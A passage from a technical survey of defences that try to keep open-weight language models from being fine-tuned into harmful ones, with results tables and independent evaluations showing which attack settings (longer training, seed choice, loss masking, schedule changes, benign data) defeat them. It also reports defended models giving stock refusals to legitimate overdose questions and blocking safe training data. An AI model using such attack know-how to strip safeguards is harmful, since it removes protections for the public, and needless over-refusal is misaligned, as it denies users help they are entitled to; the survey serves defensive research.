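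If all eight answers are refusals with a reward of 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same holds for any group of answers with identical rewards, by a lemma in *ExTra* (2026). The only remaining gradient comes from the optional penalty for drifting away from the original model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) similarly argues that GRPO can reinforce only behaviour the model already produces. Defenders face the same problem. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training loses its signal as a model's sampled answers become consistent.

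Low rewards alone don't stop the learning. If four refusals score 0.010 and four score 0.011, dividing each score's difference from the mean by the tiny standard deviation still gives advantages of −1 and +1. When the reward model gives graded scores, as Feng and colleagues' does, learning stops only if the answers themselves are nearly identical.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) had already built a defence on this idea by training models to give short, uniform refusals. After 200 steps of harmful reinforcement learning, three defended models scored at most 2.0 on a 0–10 harmfulness scale, compared with 7.3 to 9.0 for the undefended ones. Cao tested the defence on only two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and trained it separately for each. Feng and colleagues call Token Buncher the first effective defence against such attacks, but they don't compare it with Cao's.

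### Comparison with supervised attacks

Feng and colleagues attacked undefended models with both kinds of training, using harmful BeaverTails prompts and similar amounts of compute. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct include the share of answers to StrongREJECT prompts that a moderation model flagged as harmful. WMDP-evil is their version of WMDP, with each multiple-choice question rewritten to include a malicious purpose.

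| Attack | Harmful answers (%) | GSM8K (%) | WMDP-evil (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 89.4 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 30.0 | 87.6 | 30.4 |
| Supervised, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 65.5 | 33.2 | 52.1 |
| Supervised, learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | 68.1 | 49.4 | 11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6 | 89.2 | 65.3 |

An attacker who uses supervised fine-tuning gets either a model that still refuses often or one that is much worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning avoids this tradeoff. The unattacked model scores 15.0% on WMDP-evil, which is below chance, presumably because it refuses many of the questions, so the score reflects willingness to answer as well as knowledge.

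Part of the gap probably comes from the data. The supervised attack trains the model to copy the short, weak answers in BeaverTails, while reinforcement learning lets the model keep its own way of writing. Liu and colleagues used 64 answers written by a larger uncensored model for their supervised attack. It barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three benign tasks (from 87.9% to 87.7%), but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 78.3% to 66.1%. Reinforcement learning was the more effective attack on all five of their models.

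### Lowering uncertainty

Token Buncher tries to make the model so certain of its response to a harmful prompt that sampling turns up nothing to reward. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which TAR also used:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_\theta(v)\log p_\theta(v)$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. The entropy is 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens and 0.06 for a 99-to-1 choice. Unlike TAR, Token Buncher rewards low entropy, and it does so on harmful prompts before any attack.

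Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient of the attacker's expected reward $J$ is at most

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le C\sqrt{\bar H}$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy and $C$ depends on the reward and the network. A model with only two possible answers shows why. If the harmful answer has probability $p$ and earns 1 while the refusal earns 0, the gradient with respect to the harmful answer's raw score is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, about 25 times weaker.

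The theorem gives a weaker guarantee against a real attack. It treats a whole answer as a single choice, but the defence lowers the average entropy per token, and an entropy of 0.05 per token still adds up to 1 over a 20-token refusal. The theorem also limits only the gradient. The attackers in these experiments use AdamW, which rescales its steps, so a gradient ten times smaller doesn't necessarily make the step ten times smaller.

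The researchers first tried minimising entropy directly, as an ordinary loss. After an attack, the 7B model still gave harmful answers to 42.5% of the StrongREJECT prompts. The low entropy hadn't fully carried over to new prompts, and the attack amplified the harmful answers that slipped through. Token Buncher therefore uses reinforcement learning itself, which trains on a wider range of the model's own answers:

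1. Draw prompts from a pool of 10,000 harmful ones from BeaverTails and 800 ordinary ones from AlpacaEval, and sample four answers to each.
2. Reward each answer to a harmful prompt with $-\bar H$, so that more certain answers score higher.
3. Reward each answer to an ordinary prompt with minus the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's.
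4. Turn the rewards into advantages and update the weights with GRPO.
5. After the first 25 of 200 steps, alternate these updates with updates that add noise.

This reward doesn't directly train the model to refuse. It makes the model more confident in what it already tends to say, so the defence depends on the model already refusing well. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with weak refusals, gave harmful answers to 37.4% of StrongREJECT prompts before any defence, 12.1% with Token Buncher, and 12.5% after the defended model was attacked. The attack barely raised the rate, but the model was still giving a fair number of harmful answers with the defence in place.

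### Noise among the alternatives

Training a model only to be certain hides its harmful answers without removing them. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 99.9%, the words that begin a harmful answer may still be the most likely alternatives, and they return as soon as an attacker lowers the refusal's probability. Feng and colleagues saw this in the model they trained by direct minimisation.

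Their remedy, the Token Noiser, trains the model towards a partly random target at each position of its answer to a harmful prompt:

$$L_{\text{noise}} = -(1-\lambda)\log p_\theta(y^\star) - \lambda\sum_{v\ne y^\star} z_v\log p_\theta(v)$$

Here $y^\star$ is the token the model should keep choosing, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and the $z_v$ are random shares that add up to 1. The target gives 99% of the probability to $y^\star$ and scatters 1% over the remaining vocabulary. The shares are redrawn at every step, so they average out, and the model in effect learns to treat all the alternatives as about equally likely. An attacker who then drives uncertainty back up mostly raises the probability of tokens unrelated to the request.

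Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-7B with and without the noise. They used the ordinary attack and one that also rewards high entropy, to undo the defence:

| Attack | Noise | Harmful answers (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | WMDP-evil (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 2.2 | 89.0 | 57.2 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.3 | 68.8 | 45.1 | 8.0 |
| Entropy-raising | No | 71.9 | 87.8 | 56.7 | 39.2 |
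| Entropy-raising | Yes | 1.6 | 58.4 | 44.8 | 6.6 |

Low entropy stalls the ordinary attack without damaging the model, and the noise makes further training damage it. The entropy-raising attack completely defeats the low-entropy part, so only the noise protects against that attack. Even the ordinary attack may make some progress against low entropy alone. Without noise, the attacked model gave almost no harmful answers to open requests but answered 46.7% of the WMDP-evil questions correctly, which suggests that some of its refusals had weakened.

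The damaged model is still useful for many tasks, since it solves 69% of school mathematics problems and scores 45% on a test where most questions have ten options. Its replies to harmful prompts are much worse, ranging from garbled refusals to strings of mixed languages and code. Token Buncher is therefore mainly a resistance defence, with partial self-destruction as a fallback.

### Other defences under reinforcement learning

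Feng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B against four reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++), which differ mainly in how they turn rewards into advantages. The results for Qwen2.5-7B under GRPO are typical:

| Defence | Harmful answers before attack (%) | Harmful answers after (%) | WMDP-evil after (%) | GSM8K before attack (%) | Safe XSTest prompts answered before attack (%) |
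|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 78.6 | 65.4 | 89.4 | 98.4 |
| RepNoise | 1.9 | 75.4 | 62.3 | 77.0 | 44.4 |
| CTRAP | 0.0 | 68.7 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 80.0 |
| Booster | 0.0 | 57.2 | 38.5 | 69.0 | 75.6 |
| SEAM | 6.1 | 71.9 | 53.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Token Buncher | 0.0 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 87.6 | 96.0 |

With Token Buncher, the rate of harmful answers stayed below 2% across all three models and four algorithms. With every other defence, the StrongREJECT rate reached at least 46%, and the protection was gone within 50 training steps. Token Buncher also worked on Qwen2.5-14B, where the rate after an attack was 0.3%, compared with 78.9% for the undefended model.

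CTRAP and SEAM are supposed to make harmful training ruin the model, but their scores on WMDP-evil show that neither model collapsed. Feng and colleagues think that supervised attacks follow a stable path that a defender can prepare for, while reinforcement learning is less predictable. The attack may also have changed the weights too little. The reinforcement learning attack took about 100 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a product of 0.0001. In Wang and colleagues' supervised attacks on Llama-2-7b, SEAM caused a collapse only when that product reached 0.025. Liu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed a model's output probabilities on harmful prompts much less than supervised training did (a KL divergence of 0.03, against 0.18). So the attack can apparently restore compliance before the weights have moved far enough to cause a collapse. One printed answer from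 the attacked CTRAP model contains the word "error" twice, but the rest is fluent and harmful.

As with SEAM, Feng and colleagues ran the other rival defences with default settings, so tuning might have improved them somewhat.

### Attackers who adapt

Sampling more varied answers, using larger groups or training for 500 steps barely helped the attacker, and harmful answers stayed at or below 3.1%. Unfamiliar prompts worked better, with about 14% of answers harmful when the attack used requests framed as role-play and invented scenarios. Adding a tenth of that data to the defence and training for another 100 steps brought the rate down to 0.5% or less, but a developer can't do this once the weights are public. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the range of the defender's prompts limits how broadly the defence works.

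The Token Buncher paper also acknowledges that supervised training remains a weak point. It supplies the harmful answers directly, so it doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty. An attacker who begins with supervised training and continues with reinforcement learning can recover some harmful behaviour, but the model's mathematics scores fall. Adding SEAM's loss to Token Buncher made them fall further. However, these scores are compared with those of an undefended model that went through reinforcement learning only. Supervised training on BeaverTails cut even an undefended model's GSM8K score from 89.4% to 33.2%, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the defences.

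The tests cover single replies, but many current models work as agents that use tools over many steps. *Bait* (2026) proposes a separate defence against harmful reinforcement learning of agents.

### Benign training and sensitive subjects

Token Buncher had little effect on harmless fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-3B learned a number puzzle from written solutions, and school mathematics from rewards, about as well with the defence as without it. The protection survived both kinds of training, as well as further training on human preferences. After a later attack, at most 0.64% of answers were harmful. Ratings on a creativity test, which low entropy could easily have lowered, stayed within 0.1 points of the original models' ratings.

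The puzzle and the mathematics problems were unrelated to the harmful prompts. The preference data, HH-RLHF, includes harmful and sensitive requests, but Feng and colleagues report only that the protection survived this training, not how well the model learned from it. If a hospital used reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers about overdoses, the model might learn slowly, or the noise might begin to appear. The researchers did not test such a case.

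Before any fine-tuning, the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models answered was only two to three percentage points lower with the defence. But XSTest only measures whether a model answers, and low entropy could also make its replies less useful. When asked about a lethal dose of a poison, the original Qwen model declined and suggested contacting emergency services. The Token Buncher version gave only a stock apology, almost identical to its replies about arson and phishing. As with SDD's unrelated answers, the missing advice could matter most to someone asking about self-harm.

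The training prompts may also have included some legitimate questions. BeaverTails labels each question and answer as a pair, so a reasonable question with a bad answer can count as "unsafe". Feng and colleagues measured entropy only on creative tasks. Measuring entropy and answer quality on ordinary medical, legal and political questions would show how far the certainty spreads.

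## Shrinking or blocking the harmful gradient

Token Buncher mostly protects a model by leaving the attacker little gradient to follow. Several defences against supervised attacks similarly shrink the harmful gradient or stop it from reaching the weights, so that harmful training achieves little and the model keeps its general ability. SafeGrad also takes this approach, correcting a customer's gradient during training. The approach seems to harm honest customers less than building a model to collapse.

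### Booster and the fall in harmful loss

Booster started from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama2-7B separately on purely harmful examples and on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Training on harmful examples sharply reduced the model's loss on both those examples and unseen harmful ones. Training on SST2 slightly raised the loss on harmful examples and hardly changed how often the model gave harmful answers. A defence that slows the fall in this loss might therefore hinder attackers but not ordinary customers.

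Booster adds a penalty on that fall to ordinary safety training:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_a(\theta) - L_a\!\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{g_a}{\|g_a\|}\right)\right]$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and $L_a$ is the harmful loss. The bracket measures how much one simulated harmful step of length $\alpha$ would reduce the harmful loss. By default, $\lambda$ is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If $\kappa$ is the curvature of the harmful loss along the step, the bracket is roughly

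$$\alpha\,\|g_a\| - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\kappa$$

Training can lower this penalty by shortening the harmful gradient, which is the intended effect, or by increasing the curvature, which protects the model much less. With a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 20, a step of length 0.1 leaves the harmful loss unchanged, so the penalty is zero, but a step half as long still lowers the loss by 0.025.

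In Huang and colleagues' training curves, the Booster model's loss on harmful data starts lower than an ordinary safety-trained model's and then falls more slowly. Unlearning methods instead start the attacker at a higher loss, which soon falls.

Booster's results were good for 2024. When customers uploaded 1,000 SST2 examples, 10% of them harmful, a moderation model flagged 8.3% of the Booster model's answers to harmful prompts, against 33.7% without Booster. But with 2,500 examples, the rates rose to 50.9% with Booster and 75.3% without it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Booster barely helped (36.7% against 40.7%). The simulated step also needs careful tuning, since at $\alpha = 0.5$ the rate rose to 72.4%, far higher than with no defence.

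In the CTRAP tests on Llama2, Booster did well when harmful data was mixed with benign data, but did worse than having no defence when all 500 fine-tuning examples were harmful. AdamW may explain part of this, because it rescales its steps, so a purely harmful dataset can move the weights far even if its gradient is small. In a mixed batch, the larger benign gradients dominate the average, and rescaling doesn't restore the harmful examples' share of the update.

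### Antibody's two stages

*Antibody* (presented at ICLR in 2026) builds on Booster and adds a second defence during the customer's fine-tuning. The first stage tries to put the model in a flat region of the harmful loss, where no nearby weights have a much lower loss. Its measure of sharpness is

$$S(\theta) = L_a(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} L_a(\phi)$$

The researchers estimate the minimum with a single harmful step of length $\rho$, which turns $S$ into Booster's penalty. The difference is that they recompute its weight at every training step. With $s$ for the gradient of $S$ and $g_{\text{align}}$ for the gradient of the alignment loss, the weight is

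$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\; \xi - \frac{s\cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\|s\|^2}\right)$$

By default, $\xi$ is 5, so the weight is 5, the same as in Booster, when the two gradients are at right angles. The weight is smaller when safety training already flattens the harmful loss and larger when safety training makes it steeper. At the start of fine-tuning, harmful examples produced clearly smaller gradients in a model prepared this way than in one given ordinary safety training. Their gradients were also smaller than those of benign examples.

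Even short gradients add up over many steps, so the second stage gives each uploaded example its own weight. For prompt $x_i$ with target answer $y_i$, the training software compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a stock refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

$B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. A safety-trained model finds a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. If three benign examples in a batch score 2 and one harmful example scores −3, each benign example gets a weight of 0.333 and the harmful one gets 0.002, whereas ordinary training would give each of the four 0.25.

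These weights always add up to 1, so each example's weight depends only on how its score compares with the others in its batch. If all four examples were harmful and scored −3, each would again get 0.25, as in ordinary training. The second stage therefore needs benign examples to favour, and the published tests use at most 25% harmful data.

For the main results, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on four tasks, with 20% harmful examples in the data. One of the tasks, AG News, is to sort news articles by topic.

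| Task | Harmful answers, undefended (%) | Booster (%) | Antibody (%) | Task score, undefended | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 36.3 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| AG News | 34.6 | 15.9 | 1.2 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| GSM8K | 23.9 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 39.5 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 58.1 |

Antibody almost eliminates harmful answers on the three narrow tasks, usually with a better task score than undefended training. It does much worse on AlpacaEval, which most resembles the varied data a customer might use to build a chatbot. Defending both stages may matter more than Antibody's particular design. Booster followed by Lisa, an older method that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples, does almost as well as Antibody on Llama-2-7B and, on average, better on Gemma-2-9B.

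The second stage works only if the provider runs the training, because it relies on weighting the training examples. Anyone who has downloaded the model can use an ordinary procedure that treats all examples alike. On GSM8K, flattening alone reduced harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the weights reduced them to 4.4%, and an extra refusal loss in the alignment stage reduced them to 1.2%. An open release would therefore lose most of the protection beyond what flattening provides. A provider can also cap the learning rate, which matters because harmful answers increased markedly at $10^{-4}$. However, the provider has to run slower training for every customer, which took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26 in these tests.

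The extra refusal loss resembles CTRAP's collapse loss, because both apply after a simulated harmful step. *Antibody* points out that its loss uses harmful prompts instead of ordinary conversations and trains the model to refuse, which keeps the harmful examples' weights low as the customer's training proceeds. The comparison is conceptual and includes no results for the two methods under the same attack.

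### Sealing gates inside the network

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to keep an open-weight model from learning a chosen body of knowledge, without relying on refusals. That knowledge might be private facts about particular people.

The method uses gates, which control how strongly signals pass through each layer of models such as Llama and Qwen. A gate computes a number $u$ from its input $h$ and applies a function $\phi$ called SiLU. The gradient for the gate's own weights is

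$$c\,\phi'(u)\,h$$

where $c$ collects the influence of the rest of the network. The slope $\phi'(u)$ is 0.5 at $u = 0$, about −0.05 at $u = -4$ and about −0.001 at $u = -9$. A gate with a very negative $u$ therefore learns little. Preparing a model takes three steps:

1. Briefly fine-tune a disposable copy on examples of the forbidden knowledge.
2. Find the gates whose values rose most during that training, since an attacker's training would probably use them too.
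3. Discard the copy and train the original model to push those gates below a negative threshold on forbidden examples. Other loss terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability.

For the main test, Li and colleagues used TOFU, a dataset of questions about invented authors. They measured extraction strength, which reflects how readily a model reproduces the target answers. The table gives this score in percent after five epochs of attack. In one version of the test, the defender and attacker had different questions about the same authors, and in the other they had the same questions.

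| Model | Undefended | Sealed, different questions | Sealed, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

Sealing helps much more when the defender has the attacker's data. When the attacker used different questions from the defender's, sealing gave the largest model no protection. Results were better on WMDP, where the defence must remove hazardous knowledge the model already has and keep it from returning. After a short attack with unfamiliar documents, the sealed model's accuracy on biology questions was 34.1%, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. But accuracy was 34.8% with RMU, an unlearning method without sealing, so sealing itself may have added little.

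An attack also partly reverses the sealing. On the attacker's data, the average size of the slope in the selected gates was 0.400 in the original Qwen3.5-2B and 0.308 after sealing. Ten epochs of attack raised it to 0.374, undoing more than 70% of the reduction. The attacker can train every weight in the network, including those that determine the gates' inputs, so nothing keeps the gates sealed after release.

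Li and colleagues also tested whether the protection survives benign fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on economics for two epochs and then attacked it for ten. Extraction strength was 5.063% with the defence and 6.502% without it. Under a direct attack the figures were 5.377% and 6.868%, so the economics training barely changed the gap. The advantage is modest and comes from a single run. The defended model also scored lower before the direct attack, at 3.379% compared with 6.016%. The attack raised the undefended model's score only slightly and the defended model's score by more.

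The sealed models could still learn economics. After fine-tuning, their loss on economics text was within 0.005 of the undefended models' loss for all three models tested. But economics has little in common with facts about invented authors, so this result doesn't show how well a sealed model learns material close to the forbidden subject.

### A gate that stays locked

The Unidirectional Safety Gate avoids this weakness by assumption. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a provider who releases most of a model's weights for training but keeps a small component locked, perhaps by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations. They assume that attackers do not delete, replace or bypass that component.

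The component sits after the last layer of the network, before the model turns its internal activity into words. For an internal state $h$, written as a row of numbers, it first computes

$$O(h) = (h\,W h^\top)\,h$$

This multiplies $h$ by a single number, which leaves its direction unchanged. The provider builds the fixed matrix $W$ from directions at right angles to the states that harmful examples produce, so $hW$ is close to zero for harmful text. Every term in the gradient of $O$ contains $hW$ or $hW^\top$, so the gradient vanishes when both are zero. A second operation then reverses the multiplication, so the model's answers stay the same.

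That reversal weakens the mathematical argument. An operation followed by its exact inverse has no overall effect, so by the chain rule the gradient passes through the pair unchanged, however small $hW$ is, unless the multiplier is exactly zero. The blocking in the experiments must therefore come from a separate rule, which sets the gradient to zero whenever

$$\frac{\|hW\|}{\|h\|} \le \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold that the provider fixes before release. Because the component doesn't affect the model's answers, removing it would leave an ordinary, undefended model, so protection depends entirely on the lock. Huang, Zeng and colleagues describe their method of merging the component with the next layer as preliminary.

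The attack trained the last five layers of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after the attack, with the rate before it in brackets. The first two test sets, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, are standard collections of harmful requests.

| Model | Defence | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
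| Qwen3-14B | None | 55 (4) | 29 (5) | 21.5 (7) |
| | Booster | 16 (4) | 9 (5) | 30 (7) |
| | Antibody | 4 (4) | 19 (5) | 13.5 (7) |
| | Safety gate | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 7 (7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 74 (1) | 37 (4) | 78 (3.5) |
| | Booster | 62 (1) | 10 (4) | 43.5 (3.5) |
| | Antibody | 0 (1) | 13 (4) | 7 (3.5) |
| | Safety gate | 1 (1) | 4 (4) | 3.5 (3.5) |

The gate's rates don't change, as expected from the set-up. On JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the provider used to build the gate. On BeaverTails, the provider set the threshold high enough to cover all the attacker's data. If the gate blocks every example, the attacker has no gradient and the model doesn't change. The results confirm that the software works, but they don't show what happens when an attacker uses unfamiliar examples.

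Another test on Qwen3-14B used training data outside the gate's coverage. The paper describes this data as harmful in one place and benign in another. The gate still blocked all the harmful reference examples after training at learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$, but blocked none after training at $3\times10^{-4}$. The locked component hadn't changed, but training had altered the layers before it, so harmful text no longer produced the states the gate was built to detect.

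### Honest users with sensitive data

A drug-advice charity might fine-tune a model on its own answers about overdoses and dangerous drug combinations. The answers are responsible, but the questions look a lot like ones the model has learned to refuse.

With a blocking defence, the charity's model may fail to learn the task it was meant for. The clearest example is the safety gate, which blocked 21% of safe examples on Qwen3-14B and 31% on Llama-3.1-8B at the threshold used on BeaverTails. Those examples wouldn't damage the model, but it would learn nothing from them.

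*Antibody* reduces the influence of such examples without removing them. If the model prefers a stock refusal to the charity's answer, the example gets a low weight, which makes it harder for the model to learn to prefer the answer. Other examples might eventually shift that preference. The *Antibody* tests don't cover this case, since their benign data is mostly film reviews, news and school mathematics.

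Booster doesn't pick out individual examples, so the model would probably just learn more slowly from any of the charity's data that resembles harmful data. The model might also stop refusing some requests on other subjects. *DataShield* (2026) attributes this kind of loss of refusals to particular benign examples that shift a model towards compliance.

A defence that reverses the effect of harmful training carries a different risk, because the charity's data could damage abilities it never meant to change. Suppose that all gradients have length 1, the harmful and benign gradients have a cosine of −0.6, and the charity's gradient has a cosine of 0.4 with the harmful one. That is about as similar as the ordinary-looking Dolly examples in the CTRAP tests. If $q$ is the cosine between the parts of the charity's gradient and the benign gradient that lie at right angles to the harmful gradient,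 a small step changes the benign loss by

$$-\eta\,(-0.24 + 0.73\,q)$$

When $q = 0$, each step raises the benign loss by $0.24\eta$. The loss falls only if $q$ is above about 0.33, so the charity's data must have enough in common with ordinary tasks to outweigh its similarity to harmful data. Well-written answers in plain English may well meet this condition.

The limited evidence on reversal is fairly reassuring. SEAM models kept their general ability when up to 20% of an otherwise ordinary dataset was harmful, and one SEAM model refused fewer safe questions after training on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues report that SDD has no adverse effects on benign fine-tuning, but they tested this with general chatbot conversations. None of these experiments compares blocking with reversal by training models on legitimate answers about dangerous subjects and measuring both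 what they learn and what they lose.

The harm a mistake does also depends on who runs the training. A fine-tuning service can see which examples its software blocked, tell the charity, and review them by hand. Blocking is therefore the better choice for a service, because a false alarm leaves the model intact and is easy to correct. A charity using downloaded weights would have no such help, and might discover only in use that its model still refuses questions about overdoses. The case for reversal is stronger with open weights, because an attacker who gets past a blocking defence has a fully capable model. But an honest user who triggers the reversal may have to discard the fine-tuned copy, and retraining the original download on the same data would probably damage the model again.

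## Tests by other researchers, with longer and more varied training

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed each defence, who also chose the attacks. The defences have done much worse in later tests by other researchers, who repeated some of these attacks, ran them for longer, and searched for the settings that work best for an attacker.

### Repeating the attacks on TAR and RepNoise

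In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran new attacks on the public versions of two defended models. One of the researchers, Peter Henderson, had helped introduce self-destructing models.

They attacked RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text towards noise, using the original code, data and settings. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, which the original code always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times, with a different random seed for the shuffling each time. The published results fell within the range of the five runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

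The same thing happened with TAR. Its biosecurity model is meant to have lost its knowledge of bioweapons. Before an attack, it answers about 25% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. In the published results, two attacks of 1,000 steps left that score unchanged and a third raised it to about 45%. But over five seeds, the best run of each attack passed 60%, not far below the undefended model's score of about 70%. This fits the corrected results from Tamirisa and colleagues, in which repeats of one attack diverged after about 500 steps.

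The results also depended on the training code. The RepNoise code computed the attacker's loss on every token, including the prompt and the padding that fills out short examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues switched to a widely used open-source trainer and computed the loss only on the answer. The attack then made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one, and did so more consistently.

Changing the learning-rate schedule made an unreliable attack on TAR work consistently, with the same 1,000 steps and almost the same amount of computing. In the attacks that had failed, the gradients were very large during the first few steps and the attacker's loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that these steps broke the model. If so, TAR's protection depended partly on early damage to the model, which an attacker can avoid.

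They also fine-tuned both models on harmless data. A hundred ordinary Alpaca examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions, and text unrelated to bioweapons restored much of the TAR model's score on WMDP. Neither dataset contains the knowledge that the defences were meant to remove, so the models must still have had it.

### Four templates for fifteen defences

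Zloczower and colleagues looked for a weakness that many defences share. They sorted fifteen methods, twelve of them from 2025 or later, into four templates by the form of the training loss. All four include an alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$, which rewards refusals of harmful prompts and good answers to ordinary ones. $L_a$ and $L_b$ are the harmful and benign losses.

| Template | Training loss | Defences |
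|---|---|---|
| Robust region | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_b(\theta)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_a(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$ | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
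| Coupling | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD |

A robust-region defence looks for weights at which the model stays safe under any disturbance $\delta$ from a limited set $\Delta$. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training, and T-Vaccine does so only in selected layers. SAM-unlearning disturbs the weights while it suppresses unwanted answers. AntiDote disturbs the model with LoRA patches that a second network generates to undo the model's safety. LoX enlarges the main part of the weight change that safety training produced, without further training.

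Information removal raises the model's loss on harmful text and adds a term, $R_{\text{purge}}$, that scrambles the model's internal activity on that text. KT-IPA combines information removal with training against simulated attacks.

A simulated-attack defence computes the weights $\theta'$ that an attacker might reach and applies a penalty $R$ there. This approach can make a model either resist harmful fine-tuning or break under it, because Booster penalises progress on harmful data while CTRAP penalises a model that still works. A coupling defence uses a term that links better answers to harmful requests with worse answers to ordinary ones.

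The boundaries between these groups are fairly loose. Antibody also trains the model toward a flat region of the harmful loss, and AntiDote's patches are a kind of simulated attack. SDD fits the coupling template only loosely, because it uses an ordinary supervised training loss and any link between harmful and ordinary answers has to come from the data.

In every template, the defender prepares for a limited attacker. Zloczower and colleagues argue that enough training takes the model past those limits, where nothing maintains the protection. Their argument shows that these defences offer no guarantee, though some could still hold. It applies more directly to defences that resist harmful training, because they have to hold at every later step. A self-destruction defence has to last only until the model is ruined, as long as the attacker can't repair it afterwards. In Wang and colleagues'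 own attacks of up to 50,000 steps, the SEAM model never recovered.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

To test their prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model built on Mistral 7B. In each attack, they trained a model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps of eight examples. They used three peak learning rates ($10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$), for a total of 72 attacks on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. They saved each model at 21 points between the first step and the last and measured its harmfulness and capability each time.

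In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. The average is more informative than the count, since even a tiny rise counts. Some of the results at the highest learning rate are:

| Model | Defence | Harmfulness | Capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
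| Llama-2 | Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 45.1 → 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | All six | Ends at 0.515–0.527 (undefended: 0.528) | – |
| Qwen3 | VAA | Peaks at 0.363, ends at 0.241 | 45.5 → 25.5 |
| Zephyr | CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 57.4 → 50.1 |
| Zephyr | VAA | Never above 0.069 | 42.5 → 37.8 |

On Llama-3.1, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one in harmfulness, so the defences made practically no difference by the end. On Llama-2, the Vaccine model became both harmful and more capable, which is ideal for an attacker. The attack may have repaired some of the damage the defence had done.

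Most of the defences failed without an especially long attack. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The attack also used more varied data than many of the original ones. CTRAP's designers used at most 500 harmful examples and repeated them 20 times, for a total of 10,000 presentations. Zloczower and colleagues used 18 times as many different examples, for a total of 27,000 presentations. They did not vary the number of different examples, so it is hard to say how much of the failure comes from longer training and how much from more varied data.

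### VAA and CTRAP on Zephyr

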